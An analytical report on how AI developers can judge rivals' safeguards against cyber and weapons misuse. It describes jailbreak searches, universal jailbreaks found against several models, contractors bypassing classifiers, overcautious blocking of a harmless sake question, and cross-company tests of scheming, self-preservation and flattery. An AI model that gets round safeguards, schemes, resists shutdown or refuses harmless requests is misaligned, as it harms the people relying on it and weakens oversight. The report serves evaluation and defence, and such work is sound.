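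For a competitor, the results of Daybreak Blue, a form of OpenAI's trusted access, may be more useful than any of the jailbreak scores. Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4 to 92 per cent on tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is real. Because the model is the same in both cases, the difference measures fairly directly how much the ordinary safeguards block when someone asks without attempting a jailbreak. It also measures how much they hinder defenders, who write such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first.

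A competitor shouldn't treat a clean result from a rival's private testers as proof that no universal jailbreak exists. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards with more visibility than an ordinary user has, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, which it then mitigated. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI also had four private firms test the safeguards and dealt with everything they found, but the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours.

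Figures for effort are also hard to compare. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6 and an estimated 200,000 for Astra. The Astra figure covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, so the difference does not show that OpenAI cut its testing.

The public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report, and OpenAI removed information that attackers could use. A competitor therefore can't assume that a safeguard doesn't exist because the account leaves it out. It also can't give much credit to an assurance without evidence. Shortly before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI wrote that retrospective testing led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may be true, but outsiders can't judge the claim without seeing the tests.

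Readers could not rank the companies even from a complete table, because each company uses its own rules to define which requests are harmful. OpenAI let ordinary users of GPT-5.6 get help when a person was leading the search for flaws in code, but reserved large-scale automated searches for users with trusted access. Anthropic set a safety margin on Fable 5 that also blocks much low-risk dual-use work. If both companies reported a block rate of 95 per cent, the figures would cover different sets of requests.

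### What misuse reports can prove

System cards mostly describe tests run before release, while misuse reports describe what attackers did afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that some attackers got substantial help before Anthropic stopped them, but not how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones.

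One operation, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security products detected it. In another case, criminals stole a victim's AI access key, which made them look like a legitimate customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The same criminal network once used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

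The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This finding covers only cyber activity, and one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers without permission) did involve this class of model.

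The absence of cyber cases could reflect either good prevention or poor detection. The models also had less time to attract attackers, since Mythos Preview was released only in April 2026, to vetted partners, and Fable came later. A spy who can run a campaign on Opus also has little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers, so Fable's safeguards may have moved misuse to Anthropic's other models without reducing it.

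The better Anthropic's monitoring is, the more strongly the finding suggests good prevention. Suppose ten groups had misused Fable, and the monitoring had an 80 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance of missing all ten would be about one in ten million, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against misuse on that scale. If the chance of catching each group were only 20 per cent, Anthropic would miss all ten about 11 per cent of the time. A competitor that doesn't know the detection rate cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

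The assumption of independence also favours the developer. If one classifier both blocks requests and alerts investigators, a jailbreak that gets past it defeats both prevention and detection, and every group using that jailbreak will stay hidden. The distillation case shows that Anthropic can catch some abuse of its strongest models, but distillation usually takes many requests, and an attacker who wants one exploit may need only a few.

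Anthropic could help outsiders distinguish between the explanations by publishing how many attempts Fable's safeguards blocked, or by planting simulated attacks in ordinary traffic and reporting how many its investigators noticed. Competitors can also compare Anthropic's reports with those of security companies. Microsoft, for example, published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. If other investigators kept finding attacks that used Fable and that Anthropic had missed, poor detection would become the more likely explanation.

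### A gap that the documents did not show

Anthropic has since disclosed, in its August Risk Report, a failure in which it had neither prevention nor detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

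The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so no reviewer received the exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of them had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers its policy considers.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 of the others were red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged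 the right conversations, since people read fewer than a tenth of those it flagged.

A competitor studying Anthropic during those eleven months could not have found the gap by reading what Anthropic published. Anthropic released a Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was open, but later acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Buying access and testing the model would not have helped either, because the fault affected contractors' traffic, not customers'. Only someone who could trace which traffic reached the classifiers could have found it. Anthropic now believes there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

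Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms only through an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged the access during the several weeks it was possible.

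Both failures involved biological safeguards, but a similar setting could just as easily exempt traffic from cyber classifiers. A developer reading a rival's card can at least check whether it specifies which traffic each safeguard covers, who can turn the safeguard off, and whether logging continues when blocking stops. OpenAI gives some of this information for a different safeguard, the monitor that watches for Astra acting outside its user's instructions. OpenAI names one programming interface that the monitor doesn't cover, and another where, for one type of request, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation. If a card lists no exceptions, there may be none, or the company may not have looked for them.

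According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its safeguards. A competitor that only counted admitted failures would therefore rank Anthropic below companies that had disclosed none, even though the admission is also evidence that Anthropic looks for its mistakes. Anthropic says it published the failures partly so that other developers would check their own systems for the same gaps.

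## Testing a rival's model from outside

Anyone who can buy access to a rival's model can send it harmful requests and count how many it answers. For the count to be meaningful, the tester has to choose the requests, decide how hard to search for jailbreaks, run the same attempts on every model, grade the answers and estimate the resources a successful attempt requires. Each step can skew the result, and there is no standard method. Even for biology, where developers have worked on safeguards longest, there is no agreed way to compare them across models, according to the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*.

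FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) is the most fully documented test of this kind. It compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI, now SpaceXAI, through the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers. The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

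### Choosing the requests

If the developers disagree about whether a model should refuse a request, the test will record a difference in policy as a failed safeguard. Developers can differ widely on safeguards. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, recalled on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that one developer had treated a type of jailbreak as a top priority, while another had told FAR.AI that fixing it was not on its roadmap.

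FAR.AI tried to avoid the problem by using requests with little legitimate use. It prepared 360 of them, 72 per domain. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half state a harmful aim openly. The technical cyber requests cover six topics, including malware, network intrusion and data theft.

FAR.AI deliberately screened out dual-use requests, which makes the comparison fairer but also narrower, because those requests involve the hardest decisions in cyber. A rival's model could therefore do well on the leaderboard and still write exploits for anyone who claimed to be testing their own network.

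All 360 requests are harmful, so the test can't measure how much legitimate work a model refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless ones. A cyber test could use similar pairs, such as a request for ransomware and one for a program that encrypts backups. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, its overcautious safeguards treated the question as a biology risk and passed him to a weaker model.

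### Deciding how hard to search

A test that sends only plain requests can badly overstate a model's defences. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain, including cyber. The jailbreaks took roughly 15, 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The quickest to develop was already public and worked unchanged, though it was written for an earlier DeepSeek model.

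For the leaderboard, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 put together by one experienced red-teamer. The random combinations show what an attacker could find with good tools and no skill, and the expert's show how much skill adds. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random combinations produced a universal jailbreak in at least one domain, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Another expert might have done better or worse.

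FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. The omission matters most for the models that did well, since adaptive attacks are particularly useful against strong safeguards. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found that people attacking over several messages succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that automated, single-message attacks had beaten less than 10 per cent of the time.

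The style of attack can also change how models rank. Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, compared single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 models. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19 per cent) and GPT-5.4 (2.74 per cent), but multi-message attacks succeeded 11.16 and 24.68 per cent of the time. Amazon's three Nova models were harder to break over several messages than with one.

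The tests of GPT-5.6 show how much a result can depend on the search. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the model, but the UK AI Security Institute, with OpenAI's cooperation, had found some before the launch. OpenAI may have fixed all of those by July, but it's also likely that the institute searched in ways FAR.AI didn't. According to the notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

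### Keeping the conditions equal

Running every attempt on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI filtered the attempts in three stages. In each domain, an attempt first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests, then on half of 24, and finally on at least 54 of all 72. The filter probably discarded few good jailbreaks by chance, since one that would work on three quarters of requests has about a 97 per cent chance of passing the first stage.

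The model's settings are a more serious source of error. Many models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer, and FAR.AI expects more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. In Cisco's tests, switching reasoning on for Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-message attacks by 44.83 percentage points. A developer that tested its own model at the highest reasoning setting and a rival's at the lowest could measure a large gap between safeguards that are equally good.

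FAR.AI's test conditions were not quite identical, though its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes them that way. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 ran at high. If FAR.AI is right that less reasoning makes a model easier to break, this difference can't explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three and capped its answers at a shorter length.

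FAR.AI tested all four models by sending chat messages and grading the text that came back. It did not test them as agents that can run commands, which is how most of the banned accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude. A rival's safeguards may work better or worse when its model is halfway through a long task than when it is answering a question.

### Grading the answers

Developers now train some models to respond politely with harmless information instead of refusing, so checking whether an answer begins with a refusal isn't enough. FAR.AI had a small OpenAI model grade each answer three times, checking whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks.

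FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated grader. Its grades matched theirs on 89 per cent of the answers. It counted 2.3 per cent of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. In cyber, it counted no failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 11.4 per cent of successful ones.

FAR.AI argues that these errors do not affect the comparison between models, but they could affect the comparison between domains. If the missed answers are spread evenly, a cyber jailbreak has to work on about 85 per cent of requests for the grader to record 75 per cent. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would be recorded at about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent mark. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on an earlier Grok model.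 Even so, the grading may make some biology safeguards look stronger than they are.

The grader's miss rate for well-defended models is unknown because FAR.AI found no real jailbreaks in the 200 answers it checked. Those answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two models that did best.

FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which matters because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. The Cognitive Revolution describes one study that found accuracy falling by as much as 92 per cent, but also more recent work from Anthropic in which the loss almost disappeared in newer models. For cyber, a tester can find out whether the code works by running it in an isolated system. That takes more work than grading text, but a developer probably already has such a system, because it tests its own models that way.

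### What FAR.AI found, and what the costs mean

| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attempts | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak, random search, all domains | About $58 | About $278 | Over $14,200 |
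| Estimated cost of one cyber jailbreak, screening attempts first | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of one cyber jailbreak, without screening | $954 | $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The totals count jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, so 448 is not the number that worked for cyber. A developer interested in a rival's cyber safeguards has to look at the cyber results, because the domains differ a lot. For example, the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, including the two that failed in cyber.

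The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money FAR.AI spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. On those figures, it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The launch post also gives a figure of $24 for Grok in cyber alone, which appears to be the same kind of average.

FAR.AI also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and so can't spread the cost over dozens. It assumed that the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly the price per request, times the number of requests per candidate, times the number of candidates tried before one works.

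Suppose a request costs 10 cents, one candidate jailbreak in 20 passes the first check, and one in 100 is universal. The attacker sends 8 requests for every candidate and another 95 for each one that passes, an average of 12.75 per candidate. Trying 100 candidates would cost about $128. FAR.AI raises its estimate when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because a random search is less likely to find a single weakness than any one of several.

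These costs depend on the price of the model as well as its safeguards. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would appear twice as hard to break. A tester should therefore report the number of attempts alongside the cost. Most of the difference between FAR.AI's figures for Grok and Gemini comes from the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI varied its other assumptions, which changed the costs considerably but never the models' ranking.

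The $14,200 figure is an estimate of the minimum an attacker would spend to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by searching the same way as FAR.AI with the same tools. It is not what FAR.AI spent. With no successes, FAR.AI couldn't calculate a cost per success, so it took the highest success rate consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with finding nothing, and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. Someone who uses a different method, or who is told about a working jailbreak, might pay much less. The figure is the same for both models and for every domain in which the search failed, so it can't show which model has better safeguards.

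Rohin Shah, who directs AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, since FAR.AI counted jailbreaks without measuring how much each would help an attacker. But 231 universal jailbreaks in 500 attempts are hard to attribute to minor flaws. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

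### What the cut-off hides

FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain, or 54 of 72. One that worked on 50, or about 70 per cent, would not count, so a model could have hundreds of jailbreaks just below the threshold and no universal ones. Most attackers would hardly notice the difference. If an operation needed help with five separate requests, and each succeeded or failed independently, a jailbreak that worked 75 per cent of the time would get through all five about 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for one that worked 70 per cent of the time.

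A narrow jailbreak is even less likely to appear in the results. One that unlocked only malware requests would probably fail the first stage, which requires success on 4 of 8 mixed requests. But a criminal who wanted only malware would find it as useful as a universal jailbreak. In his interview, Gleave discussed the possibility that people underrate targeted jailbreaks for this reason.

A tester can reduce the problem by publishing the whole range of success rates instead of a single count. FAR.AI partly does this by charting the average success rate for each model and domain. Giving the best rate achieved on each cyber topic would also help readers see whether malware, for example, was poorly protected.

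The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale uses four scores instead of a single cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the scale rates a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero for added capability if attackers could do the same with existing models or tools. If a rival releases a poorly protected model, a jailbreak on other developers' models may therefore get a lower score even though their safeguards haven't changed. The Forum advises against relying on the draft until the Forum has dealt with the comments on it.

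### A minimum standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI tested lets a user reliably get practical help with a cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction. The aim is for developers to defend at least against common attacks that their competitors already stop. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard in July.

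Failing is more informative than passing. FAR.AI doesn't claim that a model that meets the standard is secure, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of harm. A developer that fails lacks protections that two of its competitors had in place. FAR.AI recommends several independent layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning, and says every weakness it found has a known remedy. But the strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop, according to its report, so a rival that failed in July could be trying hard and still fail in December.

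The standard could help OpenAI decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" to its own, the condition in its competitor clause. If the rival's model clearly failed, that would be good evidence that the safeguards are not comparable, at least in the layers that act on a request as it arrives. A failure would not show how quickly the rival closes abusive accounts, or whether its model has High or Critical capability, which OpenAI also has to confirm. Passing would not show that the two companies' safeguards are equally strong.

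The first version does not cover open-weight models. FAR.AI says it is working out a fair way to include them, and Gleave says none has taken FAR.AI more than a few hours to break. Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could still add a classifier to that service, but not to copies that other people have downloaded, so a developer judging such a rival should give little weight to promises of later fixes.

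### When the tester is a competitor

FAR.AI is a nonprofit. If OpenAI or Google ran the same test on Anthropic's model, the method could be identical, but the contract, Anthropic's response and the tester's incentives would differ.

A competitor can test a model through a customer account, but the developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, restrict what competitors can do with the service, or limit what customers publish about it. The terms may also include an exception for security research. The competitor needs to check the terms in force on the day of the test, including any separate usage policy and the contract for business customers. Getting written permission is safer. Li and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI, had explicit permission for every proprietary model they attacked.

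If a developer tests with the rival's permission, the rival knows which accounts are the tester's. It might exempt those accounts from bans, which would leave a layer of protection out of the test. Or it might apply stricter filters to them than to other accounts. Opening accounts under false names would avoid this, but it might breach the contract, and the rival's investigators would have good reason to treat it as an attack.

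If the rival closes the account, the tester should report that, along with how many harmful answers the model had given by then. The closure doesn't prove that attackers would be caught, since FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts and a careful attacker might send only a few dozen. Attackers can also replace their accounts more easily than a large company can. Gleave considers account bans weak for this reason, and points out that people in China buy Claude accounts through resellers although Anthropic doesn't allow them to sign up. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, so that each new account costs money but customers don't have to identify themselves.

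A competitor may also want to find that its rival is careless, because that is good for sales and, under OpenAI's policy, could help justify looser safeguards. Even an honest team's own jailbreaks would give it an unfair advantage, because it has probably already trained its model to resist them. Its model would look safer even if the rival's safeguards were better overall. The team could instead use attacks from an outside group, and choose the requests, settings and cut-off before seeing any results. It should also test its own model through an ordinary customer account.

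Paying someone else to run the test doesn't remove the problem entirely, because many testing firms depend on the developers for business. Gray Swan (2026), which evaluates models for AI companies, launched a public comparison called the Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. It pays for these public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, but many don't measure protection against misuse by customers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's newest Gemini models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Such resistance protects customers from attackers, but it is little guide to whether a model would help a customer carry out an attack.

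A competitor may not need to attack the rival's model, because FAR.AI offers other frontier developers an unredacted version of its report on request. Before publication, FAR.AI gave this version to the companies it tested.

Sharing test results helps companies fix their safeguards, so a test may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. In August, the security company F5 (2026) gave Grok 4.5 45.20 out of 100, the lowest score on its index, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. In a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third with 93.31. F5 measures resistance to attack in general, not only in cyber, and its set of attacks may have changed between editions. Even so, a developer that still relied on the August score would probably have badly underestimated its rival's defences. FAR.AI's July results also predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly harder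 to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A rival can change its classifiers without releasing a new model, so a tester should record the date, version and settings, and repeat the test shortly before making a decision that depends on it. The second test should include some jailbreaks that the rival has never seen. If these succeed and the old ones fail, the rival has probably blocked the examples it was shown without fixing the underlying weakness.

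## Assessments made with the developer's cooperation

If the developer cooperates, an external assessor (a body outside the company that tests or reviews its safeguards) can start before release, while the developer can still fix a weakness or postpone the launch. The developer can also switch off one layer of safeguards so that the assessor can test the others separately. A tester with only a customer account often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it, and so can't tell how much protection would remain if one of them failed.

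An assessor who can read the developer's internal policies knows which requests the model is supposed to refuse, and doesn't mistake an answer the developer chose to allow for a failure. With access to the logs, the assessor can check whether monitoring detected the attack, even if the model answered. The assessor can also compare jailbroken answers with what the model produces without any safeguards, because a jailbroken answer may look alarming but be much less useful than an unrestricted one. After the developer fixes a weakness, the assessor can attack the repaired version.

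The developer has to commit staff time to the assessment and trust the assessor with confidential information. It also decides how much access to give and for how long, so a good result may be partly due to what the assessor wasn't allowed to try.

### The UK AI Security Institute's procedure

The UK government's testing body set out how such an assessment should work in two publications in 2025. The first, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, recommends five steps to developers:

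1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and any assumptions. A rule that customers may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access, and others keep the first two kinds effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
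3. Gather evidence that they work, for example by red-teaming the layers together or singly, running fixed sets of requests, or attacking the model automatically. Third parties should either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside critics and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

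The fifth step, a written justification, would help a competitor most because it connects the test results to a stated requirement. But the institute accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details about their safeguards from some parties, and a competitor is likely to be one of them.

These steps don't establish how good a test result has to be. The second publication, the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, introduces a paper on that problem, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper describes how an imaginary developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk below a chosen level.

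The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get each request answered. The developer grades every answer on a scale from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. This produces a curve for each team member, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfil within a given amount of time spent evading the safeguards.

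Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because a red team that keeps losing its accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use. An outsider could hardly copy this arrangement, since only the developer can suspend a ban and report when it would have applied.

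The testers also need to be skilled and motivated. In the example, the developer hires them for their skill, pays them large sums for successful attacks, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. They have at least the resources of the attackers they stand in for, novices with less than $30,000.

### Turning hours of effort into risk

The next step is to work out whether the extra effort would put attackers off. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model. Suppose an attacker could make Q harmful requests a day to an unprotected model. Making r requests would then take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those r requests takes a further E(r) days, then

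p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success after a given time with the unprotected and the protected model. The safeguards don't make the attacker's project impossible, but they delay each stage of it. Risk is the number of attempts a year, times the damage a success would do, times the average chance of success, given how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the difference between that risk and the risk if the developer had never released the model.

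Suppose 100 attackers a year each need to make 200 requests to a model, at 10 a day. With an unprotected model this takes 20 days, and 40 attackers would persist that long. Safeguards add 30 days, and only 10 attackers would persist for the full 50 days. If everyone who finishes has a 5 per cent chance of success, the safeguards cut the expected number of successful attacks from 2 a year to 0.5. If 0.3 attacks a year would have succeeded without the model, the uplift, or the number of extra successful attacks due to the model, falls from 1.7 a year to 0.2.

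The inputs are mostly expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The toy model still shows which facts would change the answer. A rival running the calculation on another developer's AI model would need E(r). It could estimate part of E(r) from outside, but it would have to guess how much time bans add.

Because jailbreaks spread after release, the developer in the example keeps testing, pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets. It gives itself a month to respond if risk is heading for the limit. To check that a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the limit, because an attacker who has just obtained the jailbreak still has a long project to complete.

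The model assumes that nobody can cause large-scale harm in less than two weeks, which fits biological weapons much better than cyber. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also point out that one set of requests can't easily represent a domain with many routes to harm. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with these won't get help with anything worse. However, defenders need help with the cyber tasks that are closest to harmless.

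### What the institute found in OpenAI's models

When the institute tested GPT-5.5, its red-teamers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, The Decoder reports. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

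Because OpenAI supplied the requests, it could hardly reply that its policy allowed the model to answer them. An outside tester lacks this advantage and has to guess what the developer's policy forbids. The drawback is that if OpenAI had overlooked some kind of request, the result wouldn't show it.

According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post about OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. These jailbreaks worked for long agentic tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to leave the model about as capable as before on public tests of offensive cyber skills.

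| Model | Result of the institute's safeguard tests | Response | Evidence that the repair worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak after six hours | OpenAI updated the safeguards several times | The institute could not verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours | OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks | OpenAI's own statement |

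In the uplift model, a universal jailbreak is so damaging because the time it takes an attacker doesn't grow with the number of requests. If E(r) is six hours whether the attacker makes 2 requests or 200, the 50-day project in the example shrinks to a little over 20 days, and the safeguards have achieved almost nothing. Bans and repairs can make that time rise again. The six-hour figure comes from government experts, and a novice working alone would probably need far longer, unless someone shared the jailbreak.

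OpenAI had tightened its safeguards considerably between the two models. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The institute's experts still bypassed them. A developer can block much more traffic, most of it from people who aren't trying very hard, without slowing a skilled attacker much.

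This evidence is weakest on whether repairs work. OpenAI's policy is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. Retesting can show that the old attack fails, but not that the underlying weakness is gone. The institute's successive rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol came closer to checking for the underlying weakness, and every round ended with another universal jailbreak. The last round may have found all that remained, but nothing in the record suggests that it did.

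The results also predate a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. OpenAI applied the same set of safeguards to the new version, but the protection may differ even with the same classifiers, because retraining could have changed another layer of protection, the model's own refusals.

The safeguards on recent Claude models are harder to compare. The institute names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, as a model whose safeguards it has tested. But it ran its 2026 cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards deliberately switched off. Such tests can show what the model is able and willing to do, but they do not measure how well Anthropic stops a customer from misusing it. OpenAI therefore has no obvious figure for Claude to compare with the six hours for its own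 GPT-5.5.

### Why FAR.AI's search found none

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol in July, which is consistent with the institute's result. By then, OpenAI had mitigated the jailbreaks the institute reported. The institute's experts could also study how the safeguards reacted and devise new attacks, which FAR.AI's search could not do.

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attempts is good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such combinations work, but it is hardly any evidence about attacks that the search could never have produced. The same safeguards could easily stop someone with a public toolkit and a few thousand dollars, yet fail against a small team of experts in less than a day. Which result matters more to a competitor depends on the attackers it has in mind. FAR.AI's search is probably the better guide for ordinary criminals, at least until an expert's jailbreak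 leaks, while the institute's result is the better guide for a state intelligence service.

Testers may also disagree for reasons other than skill and access. For example, the four private firms that tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI may have had less time or narrower instructions than the institute. A competitor reading that "external experts" tested a model should want to know who they were and how long they spent testing it.

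### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have tested each other's models directly at least once. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of these models were already on sale.

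OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed the order of priority among conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts and schemed against their users. The models prioritised instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. In its simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to cooperate with harmful requests, while o3 compared well with Anthropic's models.

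Neither set of results measured how well the other company defended its products against cyber misuse. Each company had relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the tests could run. This left mainly the models' trained behaviour to test, which is the layer outsiders can already observe best. A result for the model alone can badly misrepresent the whole system, as OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without blocking showed. The tests also weren't specifically about cyber misuse.

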